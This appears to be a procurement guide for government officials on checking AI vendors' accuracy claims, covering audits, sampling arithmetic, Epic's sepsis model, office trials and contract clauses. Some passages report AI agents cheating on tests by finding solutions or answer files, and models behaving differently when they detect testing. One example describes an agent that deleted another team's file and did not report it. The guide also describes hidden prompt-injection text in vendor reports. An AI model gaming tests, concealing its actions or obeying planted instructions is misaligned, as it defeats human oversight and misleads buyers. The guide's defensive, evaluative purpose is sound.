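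A lack of reported failures is also less reassuring for AI than for cloud services. Elevate warns that an AI system can fail without setting off any standard alert. Suppose a chatbot answers 20,000 questions in a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If one in 50 of the residents who get wrong answers notices and complains, the city receives 20 complaints. The vendor could truthfully say that residents complained about only 0.1% of answers, even though 5% were wrong. Cloud customers can also miss a break-in for months, but their security staff have tools to detect intruders. To find wrong answers, a city has to check a sample of the chatbot's answers itself.

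### From good controls to good answers

All five differences make it risky to conclude that a system behaves well because its vendor has good controls. Careful companies may well build better products, but Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon pointed out that this premise still needs proper testing.

Missing controls are more informative than present ones, just as a missing seal of approval can be. Testing each update before release is easy to set up, so a vendor that doesn't do it may well be careless about its product too. An official can use a SOC 2 report to rule out some careless AI vendors, but not to identify which of the others have a good product.

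### Lessons that carry over

Cloud security's lessons about people and money apply to AI much better, because they don't depend on what the assessor is examining. A vendor that pays for a review wants a good result for the same reasons whether the review covers encryption or chatbot answers.

Evidence from AI directly supports this. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their confidential information. They also say that it is rarely clear from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. They propose remedies that accountants would recognise: assessors should disclose their financial ties, developers shouldn't be able to shop around for a favourable assessor, and people should wait for a period before moving between developers and assessors.

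The lesson about checking an audit's scope also applies to AI, where buyers have more to check. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one of its parts. A city would make this error if it connected a model to residents' records and relied on an audit of the model alone.

The danger of relying on earlier reviewers almost certainly applies to the security of AI services as it does to cloud services, since the same small FedRAMP office reviews both for the same busy agencies. The danger is probably greater for the behaviour of AI, because an agency that copies another's approval may be using the system for a different task from the one the first agency tested, however carefully.

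Cheap introductory offers are another familiar risk. ProPublica reports that Microsoft gave federal agencies a "free" security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks. Once agencies had installed it, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly, so they had little choice but to pay for the higher subscription later. Microsoft said its sole goal was to support an urgent government request. The AI tools that vendors offered agencies for a dollar or less could have a similar effect, depending on how an office uses them. An office whose staff only type questions into a chatbot could probably change vendors quite easily, but one that has built its case management system around one company's model would find it much harder and would then have a reason to overlook the model's faults.

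### Whether AI assurance should build on existing schemes

NIST and the accounting profession both want to build on what organisations already have. NIST (2025) says linking its AI guidance to its existing security controls can allow effective risk management "built upon existing organizational practices". Baker Tilly recommends bringing AI risks into the existing SOC 2 framework. Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, told the Journal of Accountancy that CPAs are "really well positioned" to meet the need.

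The accountants have a case, though they would gain business from this. A town clerk who has read ten SOC 2 reports knows where to find the opinion and the exceptions. The profession already has licences, independence rules and peer review, which a new group of AI assessors would need years to set up. A small vendor may also be able to afford one expanded examination but not two separate ones.

The argument against adding AI to SOC 2 is that a familiar label can make people stop asking questions. A school board that sees "AI governance: no exceptions noted" in a type of report it already trusts may decide it doesn't need a trial of its grading tool. If the report hadn't mentioned AI, someone might have noticed that nobody had tested the tool. The addition could therefore leave the board worse informed about the tool, even if every statement in the report were true. Even a joint report from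 the accounting profession, described in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, notes that many AI models are black boxes whose decisions are hard to understand.

The AICPA seems to accept that SOC 2 is not enough. As well as revising the criteria, it has partnered with the AI Underwriting Company on a separate certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). It is running a pilot and expects a full launch in early 2027. The insurer's existing AIUC-1 certificate involves much more testing of behaviour than a SOC 2 report does. CFO Dive reports that when KPMG sought one for an AI agent, the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations. KPMG said that these revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. A buyer would still need to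 know how many smaller faults there were and whether the tests resembled the buyer's own work.

Auditors' licences and disciplinary rules are worth keeping, as is the practice of sharing one security assessment among many buyers. But a report on security controls should not replace a test of the AI system's answers. When an official restates a vendor's claims, a SOC 2 report or a FedRAMP package can support claims about protecting data, but the threshold for correct answers should stay marked "no evidence" until somebody has tested the system.

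## Reading test results and running a trial

To find out whether a system gives right answers, someone has to give it cases and mark its answers. An official can read the results of someone else's test or run a small one in the office. Both require some arithmetic, but nothing harder than a square root.

### What a sample can show

Suppose a parking chatbot answers 45 of 50 questions correctly. Its score is 90%, but another 50 questions would probably have produced a slightly different score. A common rule for the margin on each side is:

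margin ≈ 2 × √(share right × share wrong ÷ number of questions)

Here the margin of error is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50), or about 8.5 percentage points. The rule is slightly inaccurate for scores near 100%, and a more exact method puts the chatbot's true accuracy between 79% and 96%. Statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval, because ranges calculated this way contain the true figure about 95% of the time.

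| Result | Score | Plausible range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |

A city that wants 95% accuracy can't tell from 45 correct answers out of 50 whether the chatbot meets the target or misses it badly. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions. The margin allows only for luck in drawing the questions, so if the vendor picked easy ones, using more of them won't make the result reliable.

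Officials often have to compare two scores. Suppose vendor A's chatbot gets 45 of 50 questions right and vendor B's gets 42 on the same questions. The useful evidence comes from the questions that only one chatbot got right. If only A was right on four and only B was right on one, the difference could easily be luck. Two equally good chatbots would split five such questions at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time, the same as the chance of getting at least four heads or at least four tails in five coin tosses. The official should choose between these vendors on price or another factor, or test both chatbots on more questions.

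Serious mistakes need a different rule, because officials hope to see none. If a system makes no serious mistakes in *n* trials, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials. A system with a 1% rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 trials without a serious mistake. If residents ask 10,000 questions a year, a 1% rate would mean about 100 serious mistakes a year.

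After 50 trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 6%, which is still high for a mistake like telling a resident to ignore a valid fine. Very low advertised rates take far more checking to support. By the same rule, Pieces Technologies would have needed someone to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to support its figure of less than one per 100,000.

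### Why most alarms are false when the target is rare

Many systems that governments buy look for something uncommon, such as fraud, a weapon or a dangerous illness. Even a fairly accurate system of this kind can raise mostly false alarms.

Hospitals provide unusually clear figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the hospital visits in the analysis involved sepsis. The researchers set the alarm so that it caught 60% of those cases, and at that setting it correctly stayed silent for 83% of the other patients. In 10,000 visits, that works out as follows:

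| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 246 | 164 | 410 |
| No sepsis | 1,630 | 7,960 | 9,590 |
| Total | 1,876 | 8,124 | 10,000 |

Only 246 of the 1,876 alarms (13%) are correct. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 23 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms.

The odds formula for judging a vendor's documents gives the same answer. An alarm is 60 ÷ 17, or about 3.5, times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without. An alarm therefore raises the probability of sepsis from 4% to 13%. This makes it informative, but a nurse should still expect about seven in eight alarms to be false.

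An alarm from a weapons scanner at a school would be much less likely to be correct. In an invented example, 1,000 pupils come through the door on each of 180 school days, and one entry in 10,000 involves a weapon. The scanner catches 90% of weapons and stops 4% of pupils who have none. Over the year it catches about 16 of the 18 weapons and stops unarmed pupils about 7,200 times, or 40 times a day. Catching 16 weapons may justify those stops. But staff who search 40 bags a day and almost never find a weapon may stop searching carefully, and then miss weapons the scanner has flagged.

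An official should therefore ask how many alarms to expect in a week and how many of those will be right. Vendors tend to leave out both numbers. A vendor can't give the second without knowing how common the target is in this office, and the office may have to supply that figure from its own records. Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to ask technical experts what false positives and false negatives would mean in practice, including legally.

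### Epic's sepsis model, 2021 and 2026

The software in the Michigan example comes from Epic Systems, a health records company (unrelated to EPIC, the privacy group). The first version was the algorithm that scored 76–83% according to Epic and 63% in an outside study. The history since then is more favourable to Epic, and buyers can learn from both periods.

Those percentages measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, not its accuracy. A score of 63% means that, given a random patient who develops sepsis and a random patient who doesn't, the model rates the first as higher risk 63% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Specialists call this measure the AUROC, or area under the curve, and usually write it as 0.63. It doesn't show how many alarms are false, so a buyer needs the other figures too.

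The outside study covered 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports how Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's figure was better than theirs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the government health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A warning is of little use to a doctor who is already treating the patient. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what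 counted as sepsis and when it began. A hospital that asked only whether Epic's figure was true could have received an honest "yes" without learning about these differences.

Other hospitals got results closer to Michigan's than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 920,000 cases and found a result of 0.65. Results varied enormously between sites. The model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic told the journalist Vaidya that the review mostly covered its first-generation models.

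That was a fair reply. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly matched the vendor's. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site.

The good result came after all four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning. At Michigan, the analysis left out 30% of the sepsis cases because those patients had no blood count in their first hour, and the model can't predict sepsis reliably that early without one. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alarm at a risk score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many patients or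 overwhelmed its nurses with alarms. Even at the best site, about three-quarters of the alarms were false.

The unit of counting can affect the results as much as the definition of sepsis. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Another test of the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that 14.5% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. When the researchers counted each prediction separately, only about 4% of the alerts were right. Both figures are valid, but the first is useful to a hospital that wants a watch list, while the second is closer to what a nurse with a pager would experience.

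According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. A hospital board that read only the 2021 headlines would judge the new version too harshly. If it read only the 2026 study, it might not realise that its own hospital was still running the old version.

### How published scores mislead

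Epic's first version had trouble partly because its tests did not resemble the buyers' hospitals. Similarly, federal emergency officials told GAO that they expected their damage assessment model to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data. An official can ask where the test cases came from and, if the setting was very different from their own, treat the score as a reason to run a trial.

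A model may also have been trained on the test questions. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which can include published tests and their answers. A high score may then show only that the model has memorized the answers, and officials can't tell this from the score alone.

AI agents with access to the web or the test's files may look for the answers during the test. NIST calls this solution contamination. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the effect for Dreadnode, a security company, by running 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and auditing every run. On average the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer in the test's files. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating, but even under the strictest instructions, eight models still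 passed some exercises by cheating.

An earlier NIST review found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one set of hacking exercises, so how much cheating a review finds evidently depends a lot on the models, the set-up and how closely someone looks. A buyer can't check thousands of logs but can ask the vendor whether the system had internet access during the test and whether anyone read the logs afterwards.

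Selective reporting can mislead even when the model doesn't cheat. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time has a 22% chance of scoring 90% or more by luck on a single test of 50 questions. If the vendor runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one produces a score of 90% or more is 92%, and the vendor can truthfully report that score in its brochure. Officials can guard against this by asking how many tests the vendor ran and asking to see all the results.

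Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What Gray Swan's tracker can and can't settle

Independent testers can avoid some of these problems. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on 17 safety tests. Gray Swan writes the questions itself and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. It also publishes every result, which deals with selective reporting.

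One of the tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behaviour that specialists call reward hacking. In an example that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. These are some of the scores:

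| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are too large to be luck, and they also appear within single product families. The worst model in the table and one of the better ones are both called Gemini, so a vendor who says "our tool is built on Gemini" has told the official almost nothing about this risk, and the official needs to know the exact version.

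Smaller differences are much less certain. The score is an average across 25 scenarios. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. An agent that cheated occasionally in many scenarios could get the same score, though an office might view the two differently. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which shows how consistently an agent behaves in a given situation but doesn't add new situations. The company puts Claude Opus 5.5 between 1.2% and 7.8%. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing it over a rival at 6% or rejecting it for one at 2%.

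Models also rank differently depending on the hazard tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to hidden instructions in one test, so a buyer can't use a single ranking to identify the safest model.

Gray Swan's tests also differ from the way a city would use AI. Gray Swan tests models on their own, while a city buys a product built around one, and few of the city's tasks will look like clearing a file store. An agent that never cheats can still be wrong about parking fines, because being honest about a task doesn't make it good at the task. A city should take the cheating scores seriously if it plans to let an agent act on its own, for example by changing residents' records, but they matter much less for a chatbot that only quotes the parking code.

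Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more tests. That gives it some reason to keep developers happy, though Nvidia's model did very badly in the test of hidden instructions. A buyer can reasonably use the tracker to avoid the worst models and to decide what to ask about the rest.

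### Running a small trial

A trial in the office shows how the system performs on that office's own cases, which outside testers can't show. The White House budget office tells federal agencies to test AI before awarding a contract. According to GAO, the budget office's guidance also says that the test data should be as close as possible to the data the system will process in use, and that the vendor should have no access to it. Cities and school districts aren't bound by this guidance, but they can follow it.

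Take the parking chatbot again. The city wants at least 95% of answers correct and complete in both English and Spanish. A trial could go like this:

1. **Draw real cases.** The parking office takes last year's emails and picks every fiftieth one until it has 100 questions in each language. It removes names and licence plates but leaves the spelling mistakes, because residents will keep making them.
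2. **Add the dangerous cases separately.** Staff write 20 more questions about the situations that worry them most, such as disabled permits or a car that has just been towed. They report these results on their own, since mixing them in would distort the percentage.
3. **Write the answers first.** A parking officer writes down what a correct answer must contain, before anyone sees what the chatbot says. A fluent wrong answer is persuasive, and an officer who reads it first may decide that it is close enough.
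4. **Fix the pass mark.** The official emails it to a colleague, with the date, before the trial starts.
5. **Run the questions.** Someone from the city types them in, using the version the city would buy, and saves every answer.
6. **Mark the answers blind.** The officer marks them against the written key without knowing which system produced which answer.

The last step works best if the office has other answers to compare with the chatbot's. It can put the same questions to a second vendor or to its own telephone staff, then remove the labels and shuffle the answers. Including the staff is a good idea even with one vendor, because the city needs to know whether the chatbot improves on what it already has. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for spotting signs of suicide risk in survey answers before it went into regular use, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the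 cost.

A second officer should mark about 30 of the same answers. If the two officers disagree on six of them, the marking key is too vague, and a three-point difference between vendors is meaningless until the officers fix the key.

Choosing the pass mark involves a trade-off, which the next table shows for a single language.

| True accuracy | Chance of getting at least 48 of 50 | Chance of getting at least 95 of 100 |
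|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 98% |
| 95% | 54% | 62% |
| 90% | 11% | 6% |
| 85% | 1% | 0.2% |

With 100 questions and a pass mark of 95, a chatbot that is right only 90% of the time will rarely pass, but one that exactly meets the city's target will fail almost four times in ten. Lowering the mark to 92 would raise the pass rate to 94% for the chatbot that meets the target and to 32% for the weaker one. The city has to decide which mistake would be worse, rejecting a chatbot that meets its target or accepting one that doesn't. It should decide before the test, because a team that has spent two months with a vendor it likes will find reasons to accept a score of 93.

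A 200-question test takes only about 23 hours of staff time, assuming five minutes to write each expected answer and two to mark each reply. In a formal tender, the city can announce the method and the pass mark to every bidder while keeping the questions secret.

A vendor can usually see whatever customers type into its system, so the office should treat those 200 questions as no longer secret and keep another batch for retesting under the contract.

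When staff see a predictive system's warning, they may act on it, and their action may then look like proof that the warning was right. Wong and colleagues point out that this could have inflated the sepsis model's results, because alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the system on current cases while hiding its output. The office then compares the predictions with what happened. If that would take too long, the office can use closed cases from last year, as long as the system gets only the information that was available at the time.

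A small trial has limits that the official should write next to the result. It will miss rare disasters, as the 3/*n* rule shows. Last year's emails won't include questions about next year's rules. A list of single questions also leaves out residents' arguments, follow-up questions and photographs. Having staff use the system for a few weeks, with the chance to correct its answers before residents see them, would reveal some of these problems.

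### Why a demonstration is not a trial

Vendors usually offer a demonstration, and it can be impressive. The presenter asks ten questions and the chatbot answers all ten correctly.

A perfect score would be some evidence of accuracy if the ten questions were a random sample of residents' questions. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting all ten, and one that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance, so a perfect score would be more than five times as likely from the better chatbot. But a presenter who tried the questions the evening before will show only the ones that worked, and almost any chatbot can then get ten out of ten. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1, so the official learns what the interface looks like but almost nothing about the chatbot's accuracy.

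A demonstration is a good way to see whether staff could use the system, how it shows its sources, and how it responds to silly questions. With little effort, an official can make the demonstration more useful by bringing ten real questions, with answers, that the vendor hasn't seen. If the vendor objects to typing them in, the official learns more from that objection than from ten polished answers.

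### Where to get help

Few offices have a statistician or a software engineer to spare. Federal officials dealt with this shortage in several ways that smaller buyers can at least partly copy.

Maven is a Defense Department programme that uses AI to pick out possible targets in images for people to assess. Its officials told GAO that they gave relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested the products before committing to larger ones. A county could do the same with two vendors and a few thousand dollars each. Paying for a trial also makes it easier for the county to insist on its own terms, since the vendor is no longer doing it a favour. The evidence that this works is the officials' own account, which GAO describes as a lesson learned, not a measured result.

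The General Services Administration (GSA) runs USAi, a shared environment where federal agencies can try models from several companies. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* describes it as a sandbox for testing and experimenting before deployment. GSA officials repeatedly run the same tests on the leading models, partly to see whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. An agency that uses these results doesn't have to run its own general comparison of models, but it still has to test its own cases. GSA officials said that systems with serious effects on people need extra testing.

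A city can't count on access to a federal platform, but a state could build something similar for its towns, with a few products installed in one place and a procedure for running a town's questions through them. Twenty towns could also pool their parking questions into a larger test than any of them could write alone. Each town would still need to look at the results for its own questions, since Epic's scores varied so much from one hospital to the next.

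Agencies have struggled to share results. Veterans Affairs didn't write down what it had learned from the suicide-risk tool, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. Officials at all the agencies GAO examined said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. The four agencies that received recommendations agreed to start collecting lessons systematically. Even a single page listing the questions, the pass mark and the score would help the next buyer.

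An expert who can spare only an afternoon should use it to review the trial plan before the trial starts. The official can ask the expert whether the cases are a fair sample, whether the measure covers the most harmful mistakes, and whether luck alone could produce the same result. A university statistics department, a state auditor or a larger neighbouring city may have a suitable expert. The expert shouldn't be someone the vendor suggested, and should disclose any past work for the vendor or a competitor.

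### Using AI to read the documents

A language model can read a 150-page SOC 2 report in a minute, and it is sensible to use one for some jobs. It can list the dates, products, subcontractors and exceptions in the report, identify which of the office's 20 questions the vendor left unanswered, and explain technical sentences in plain words.

It is harder to establish how accurately models do this with assurance documents. The closest evidence comes from organisations that use models to read long records of what AI agents did in tests. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, used a model to look for cheating and estimated how much it missed by trying it on examples that people had already identified. AISI warns that its figures for cheating are lower bounds because the model may have overlooked some cases. NIST had people confirm each case it reported, and it also warns of missed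 cases. A town clerk using a chatbot won't have spent time improving the tool, as specialists at both organisations had.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, so it plants shortcuts in its tasks whose use a program can detect with certainty. Officials can do something similar before relying on a model. They can take a report they know well, introduce five faults into a copy, such as an expired date or a product missing from the scope, and ask the model to find what is wrong. If it finds only two, they know not to rely on it when it reports no faults. If it finds all five, that is encouraging, but five is a small sample and the model could still be missing many faults.

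The official should ask the model for the page and exact sentence behind each point it raises, then check them in the document. This takes seconds and catches invented findings. It doesn't reveal faults the model missed, so the official should still read the opinion, the scope and the exceptions personally.

The choice of model also raises a conflict of interest. If a city uses a company's model to assess a product built on that company's technology, the company has a stake in the verdict, whether or not that affects the answer. A competitor has the opposite stake, so the official can ask both companies' models and look into any disagreement. Companies that sell document-reading tools may also sell compliance services to the vendors whose documents those tools read, so it is worth asking whether this vendor is a customer.

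A vendor could also hide instructions in its report, such as a line of white text on a white page telling any AI system to describe the report as excellent. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the hazard on which Gray Swan's ranking changed so much. Faisal reports a success rate of 94.3% for attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in a test that allowed 15 attempts. Copying the document's text into a plain text file will expose the crudest version of this trick by making the hidden words visible.

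The official should read the confidentiality agreement before uploading a SOC 2 report, because pasting the report into a public chatbot may violate the agreement. An office with its own approved AI service can ask the vendor for permission to use that service on the report.

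## Writing the claim into the contract and checking it after purchase

A trial shows how one version of a system did on one batch of cases, but an office may use the system for years while the vendor changes the model. A contract can hold the vendor to its claim throughout that time. Negotiating the contract also gives the official new evidence before the purchase, because some vendors will refuse to include the claims they advertise.

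### What a vendor's signature is worth

Printing "95% accurate" in a brochure costs a vendor almost nothing, whether or not the figure is true. Promising to refund $30,000 if the figure is wrong is much riskier for a vendor whose figure is false than for one whose figure is true. A vendor's willingness to make that promise is therefore evidence for the claim, and an official can assess it without knowing anything about machine learning.

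In an invented example, a vendor expects a $15,000 profit on a city's contract for a parking chatbot. The city will test the chatbot once on 100 new questions, and the vendor will refund $30,000 if fewer than 92 answers are right.

| | Chatbot is right 95% of the time | Chatbot is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing the test | 6% | 68% |
| Average refund | $1,800 | $20,400 |
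| Profit after the average refund | $13,200 | −$5,400 |

A vendor that knows its chatbot is right only 90% of the time should refuse these terms or ask for a lower figure. If a vendor advertises 95% but will guarantee only 80%, part of the gap may be an allowance for bad luck, and the official should ask the vendor to explain the rest.

The promise deters a false claim only if the claim would cost the vendor more than its profit:

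average cost of a false claim = refund × chance that the office tests × chance that the system fails × chance that the office collects

A $10,000 refund would cost the vendor of the weaker chatbot $6,800 on average, and the vendor would still make $8,200. If vendors expect only one city in four to run the test, even the $30,000 refund would cost that vendor $5,100 on average.

Letting the vendor fix the fault first also weakens the promise. If the vendor pays only after its chatbot fails two tests, the average refund drops to $13,800, because a chatbot that stays at 90% fails both about 46% of the time. That is less than the profit. The second chance is still worth offering, because a sound vendor would almost never pay through bad luck and a weak one might repair its chatbot. But the city would need a refund of about $33,000 to keep the deterrent. A lawyer should check the amount, since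 American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks more like a punishment than a fair estimate of the buyer's loss.

Whether the office can collect depends on the vendor. A start-up close to bankruptcy, as AllHere was, can promise any refund because it won't be in business to pay it. Other vendors are too important to punish, as Microsoft was by the time FedRAMP ruled on GCC High. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) gives a possible AI example. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had warned that xAI's chatbot Grok broke the federal requirement for neutral and objective AI. A White House official told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but according to Hickok the administration took no action and kept expanding its use of Grok.

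A signature is also weak evidence if the vendor is wrong about its own product. A company that has never tested its system may sign confidently, so the office still has to run the test.

Refusals also need careful interpretation. If 60% of sound vendors and 15% of unsound ones would accept the terms, an official who is initially 50% confident that a vendor is sound should become 80% confident if it accepts and 32% confident if it refuses. A refusal, like an unanswered question, is weaker evidence when the vendor is too large to need the customer, but the office would still be buying without a guarantee.

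### Turning the claim into terms

Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which only the contract's own text binds the two sides. The brochure, the questionnaire answers and the salesperson's emails may then count for nothing unless the official attaches them. Vendors' standard terms also often disclaim any promise that an AI system's output is accurate. The restated claim therefore has to go into the contract itself, for example like this:

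> The vendor warrants that the system, as configured for the city, answers at least 95% of residents' parking questions correctly and completely in each language. The city may test this with questions it chooses, and the parking office will mark the answers.

A vendor could fairly object that the city would be judging its own case, so the two sides could agree that a parking officer from another city will settle disputed answers.

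The warranty needs other terms to support it, and each one costs the office something.

| Term | What it can reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Whether the vendor trusts its own figure | Negotiating time, and probably a higher price |
| Notice of model changes | That the trial result may be out of date | Little by itself, but somebody has to retest |
| Right to test and audit | Wrong answers; in an audit, missing records or safeguards | Staff time for a test, a specialist's fee for an audit |
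| Incident reports | Faults that other customers found first | Time to separate serious reports from trivial ones |
| Repeat tests | A decline that the vendor missed or didn't report | About 23 hours for 200 new questions |
| Exit and data return | Whether the office could really leave | A practice export, and perhaps a fee |

An official can borrow several of these terms from the clause that GSA issued in autumn 2026 for federal purchases of large language models. A vendor that is replacing a model must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new version alongside the old one. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that notice alone isn't enough, because a buyer who knows when a model will disappear still doesn't know whether its replacement works on the buyer's own cases.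 Thirty days is enough for a city with unused questions and an answer key ready, because marking 200 answers takes about seven hours.

A vendor that builds on another company's model can't promise as much. If that company retires the model, the GSA clause requires the vendor only to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. A vendor that needed six weeks to adapt its product would have left its customers 19 days to test it. Zava suggests asking the vendor for its own migration dates and the model company's original notice.

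The vendor must also report any material change that makes the model less truthful or weakens its safeguards. The deadline is seven days after the vendor identifies the change, so it never starts if the vendor doesn't check for such changes.

Repeat tests cover that gap. Suppose a chatbot answers 20,000 questions a year, and an update cuts its accuracy from 95% to 85% the day after a test. The chatbot would then give 2,000 more wrong answers a year. About 1,000 of them would occur before the next test if the office tests twice a year, and about 500 if it tests quarterly. A 100-question test with a pass mark of 92 would catch a drop that large about 97% of the time.

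The tests should use the product as staff and residents use it. The GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the deployed system, and Zava recommends trying this during the pilot, since a separate copy of the model may behave differently from the configured product. For a nonexpert, a right to test is usually more useful than a right to inspect the vendor's code, which agencies have sometimes had but been unable to use. An audit is still useful for checking records, for example to see whether the vendor reviewed the mistakes it promised to review.

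Emergency officials found that their damage model confused types of dwelling. An incident term could have helped, because it would have required the vendor to warn its other customers. The term should define an incident by its effect, such as "any answer that could cause a resident to lose a benefit", because a vendor that chooses the definition may count only security breaches. The office should also receive its own users' complaints. Hickok warns that when reports go only to the vendor, the company with the most to lose decides what to do about them.

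If the system is an agent that acts on its own, the office needs records of what it did. The GSA clause calls for a summary of the system's steps, such as which sources it consulted, as far as the system records them. The clause also states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A clerk can still use it to find that the chatbot took a wrong fine amount from last year's parking code.

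At the end of the contract, the vendor must permanently delete government data, including less obvious copies such as a model it fine-tuned (trained further) on that data, and provide a written record of the deletion. An official can't verify the deletion and has to treat the record as a self-report. It is easier to check whether the office can get its data back. The office can ask for a practice export in the first month, before any dispute, and see whether anyone can open the files.

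### What federal rules require

Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) govern how federal agencies buy AI. One of them, M-25-22 of April 2025, covers AI in general and directs agencies to keep rights to their data, avoid being locked in to one vendor, and monitor performance after the award. The law firm McCarter & English expects that vendors will have to negotiate service level agreements, which set figures for things like error rates and response times.

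OMB issued the second memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025. It applies mainly to large language models and carries out an executive order that requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must write these principles into new contracts, but must change existing ones only "to the extent practicable".

Hickok's main criticism is that the December memorandum, M-26-04, lets vendors evaluate themselves. It doesn't mention the independent evaluation that M-25-22 requires. It accepts a vendor's own test scores and summary documents without setting a minimum level of detail, so vendors can reply in generalities, as many did on the GovAI FactSheet. Hickok's organisation has long campaigned for independent evaluation, but the more than 20 procurement professionals Hickok interviewed also agreed that it is needed.

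The criticism is fair, though the omission may matter less than it seems. M-26-04 adds to the earlier memorandum without replacing it, so an agency can still insist on an independent test. But a busy contracting officer might collect only the documents that the newer memorandum lists and not ask for a test.

GSA's clause partly answers the criticism by reserving the government's right to test models for bias, truthfulness and safety. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may also suspend use of a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a policy that remains in force until GSA withdraws it or puts it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the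 clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms accepted with a click. A vendor has 72 hours to report its own material violations of the clause.

The clause has two important gaps for someone checking a claim. It covers only products in which a language model is a material feature, so it excludes software that predicts sepsis or flags benefit fraud by other methods. It also requires the vendor to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, but GSA set no accuracy figure, so a product can score 80% on an agency's test without the vendor breaching the clause. The agency still has to write its own threshold into the contract.

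GSA also softened the clause after vendors objected. The law firm PilieroMazza called the June draft's terms on access to new models "far less burdensome" than the previous version's. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), that draft also gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA could end a contract for cause. Under the final version, a vendor whose contract GSA ends for cause owes at most 25% of the affected order towards the cost of decommissioning its system.

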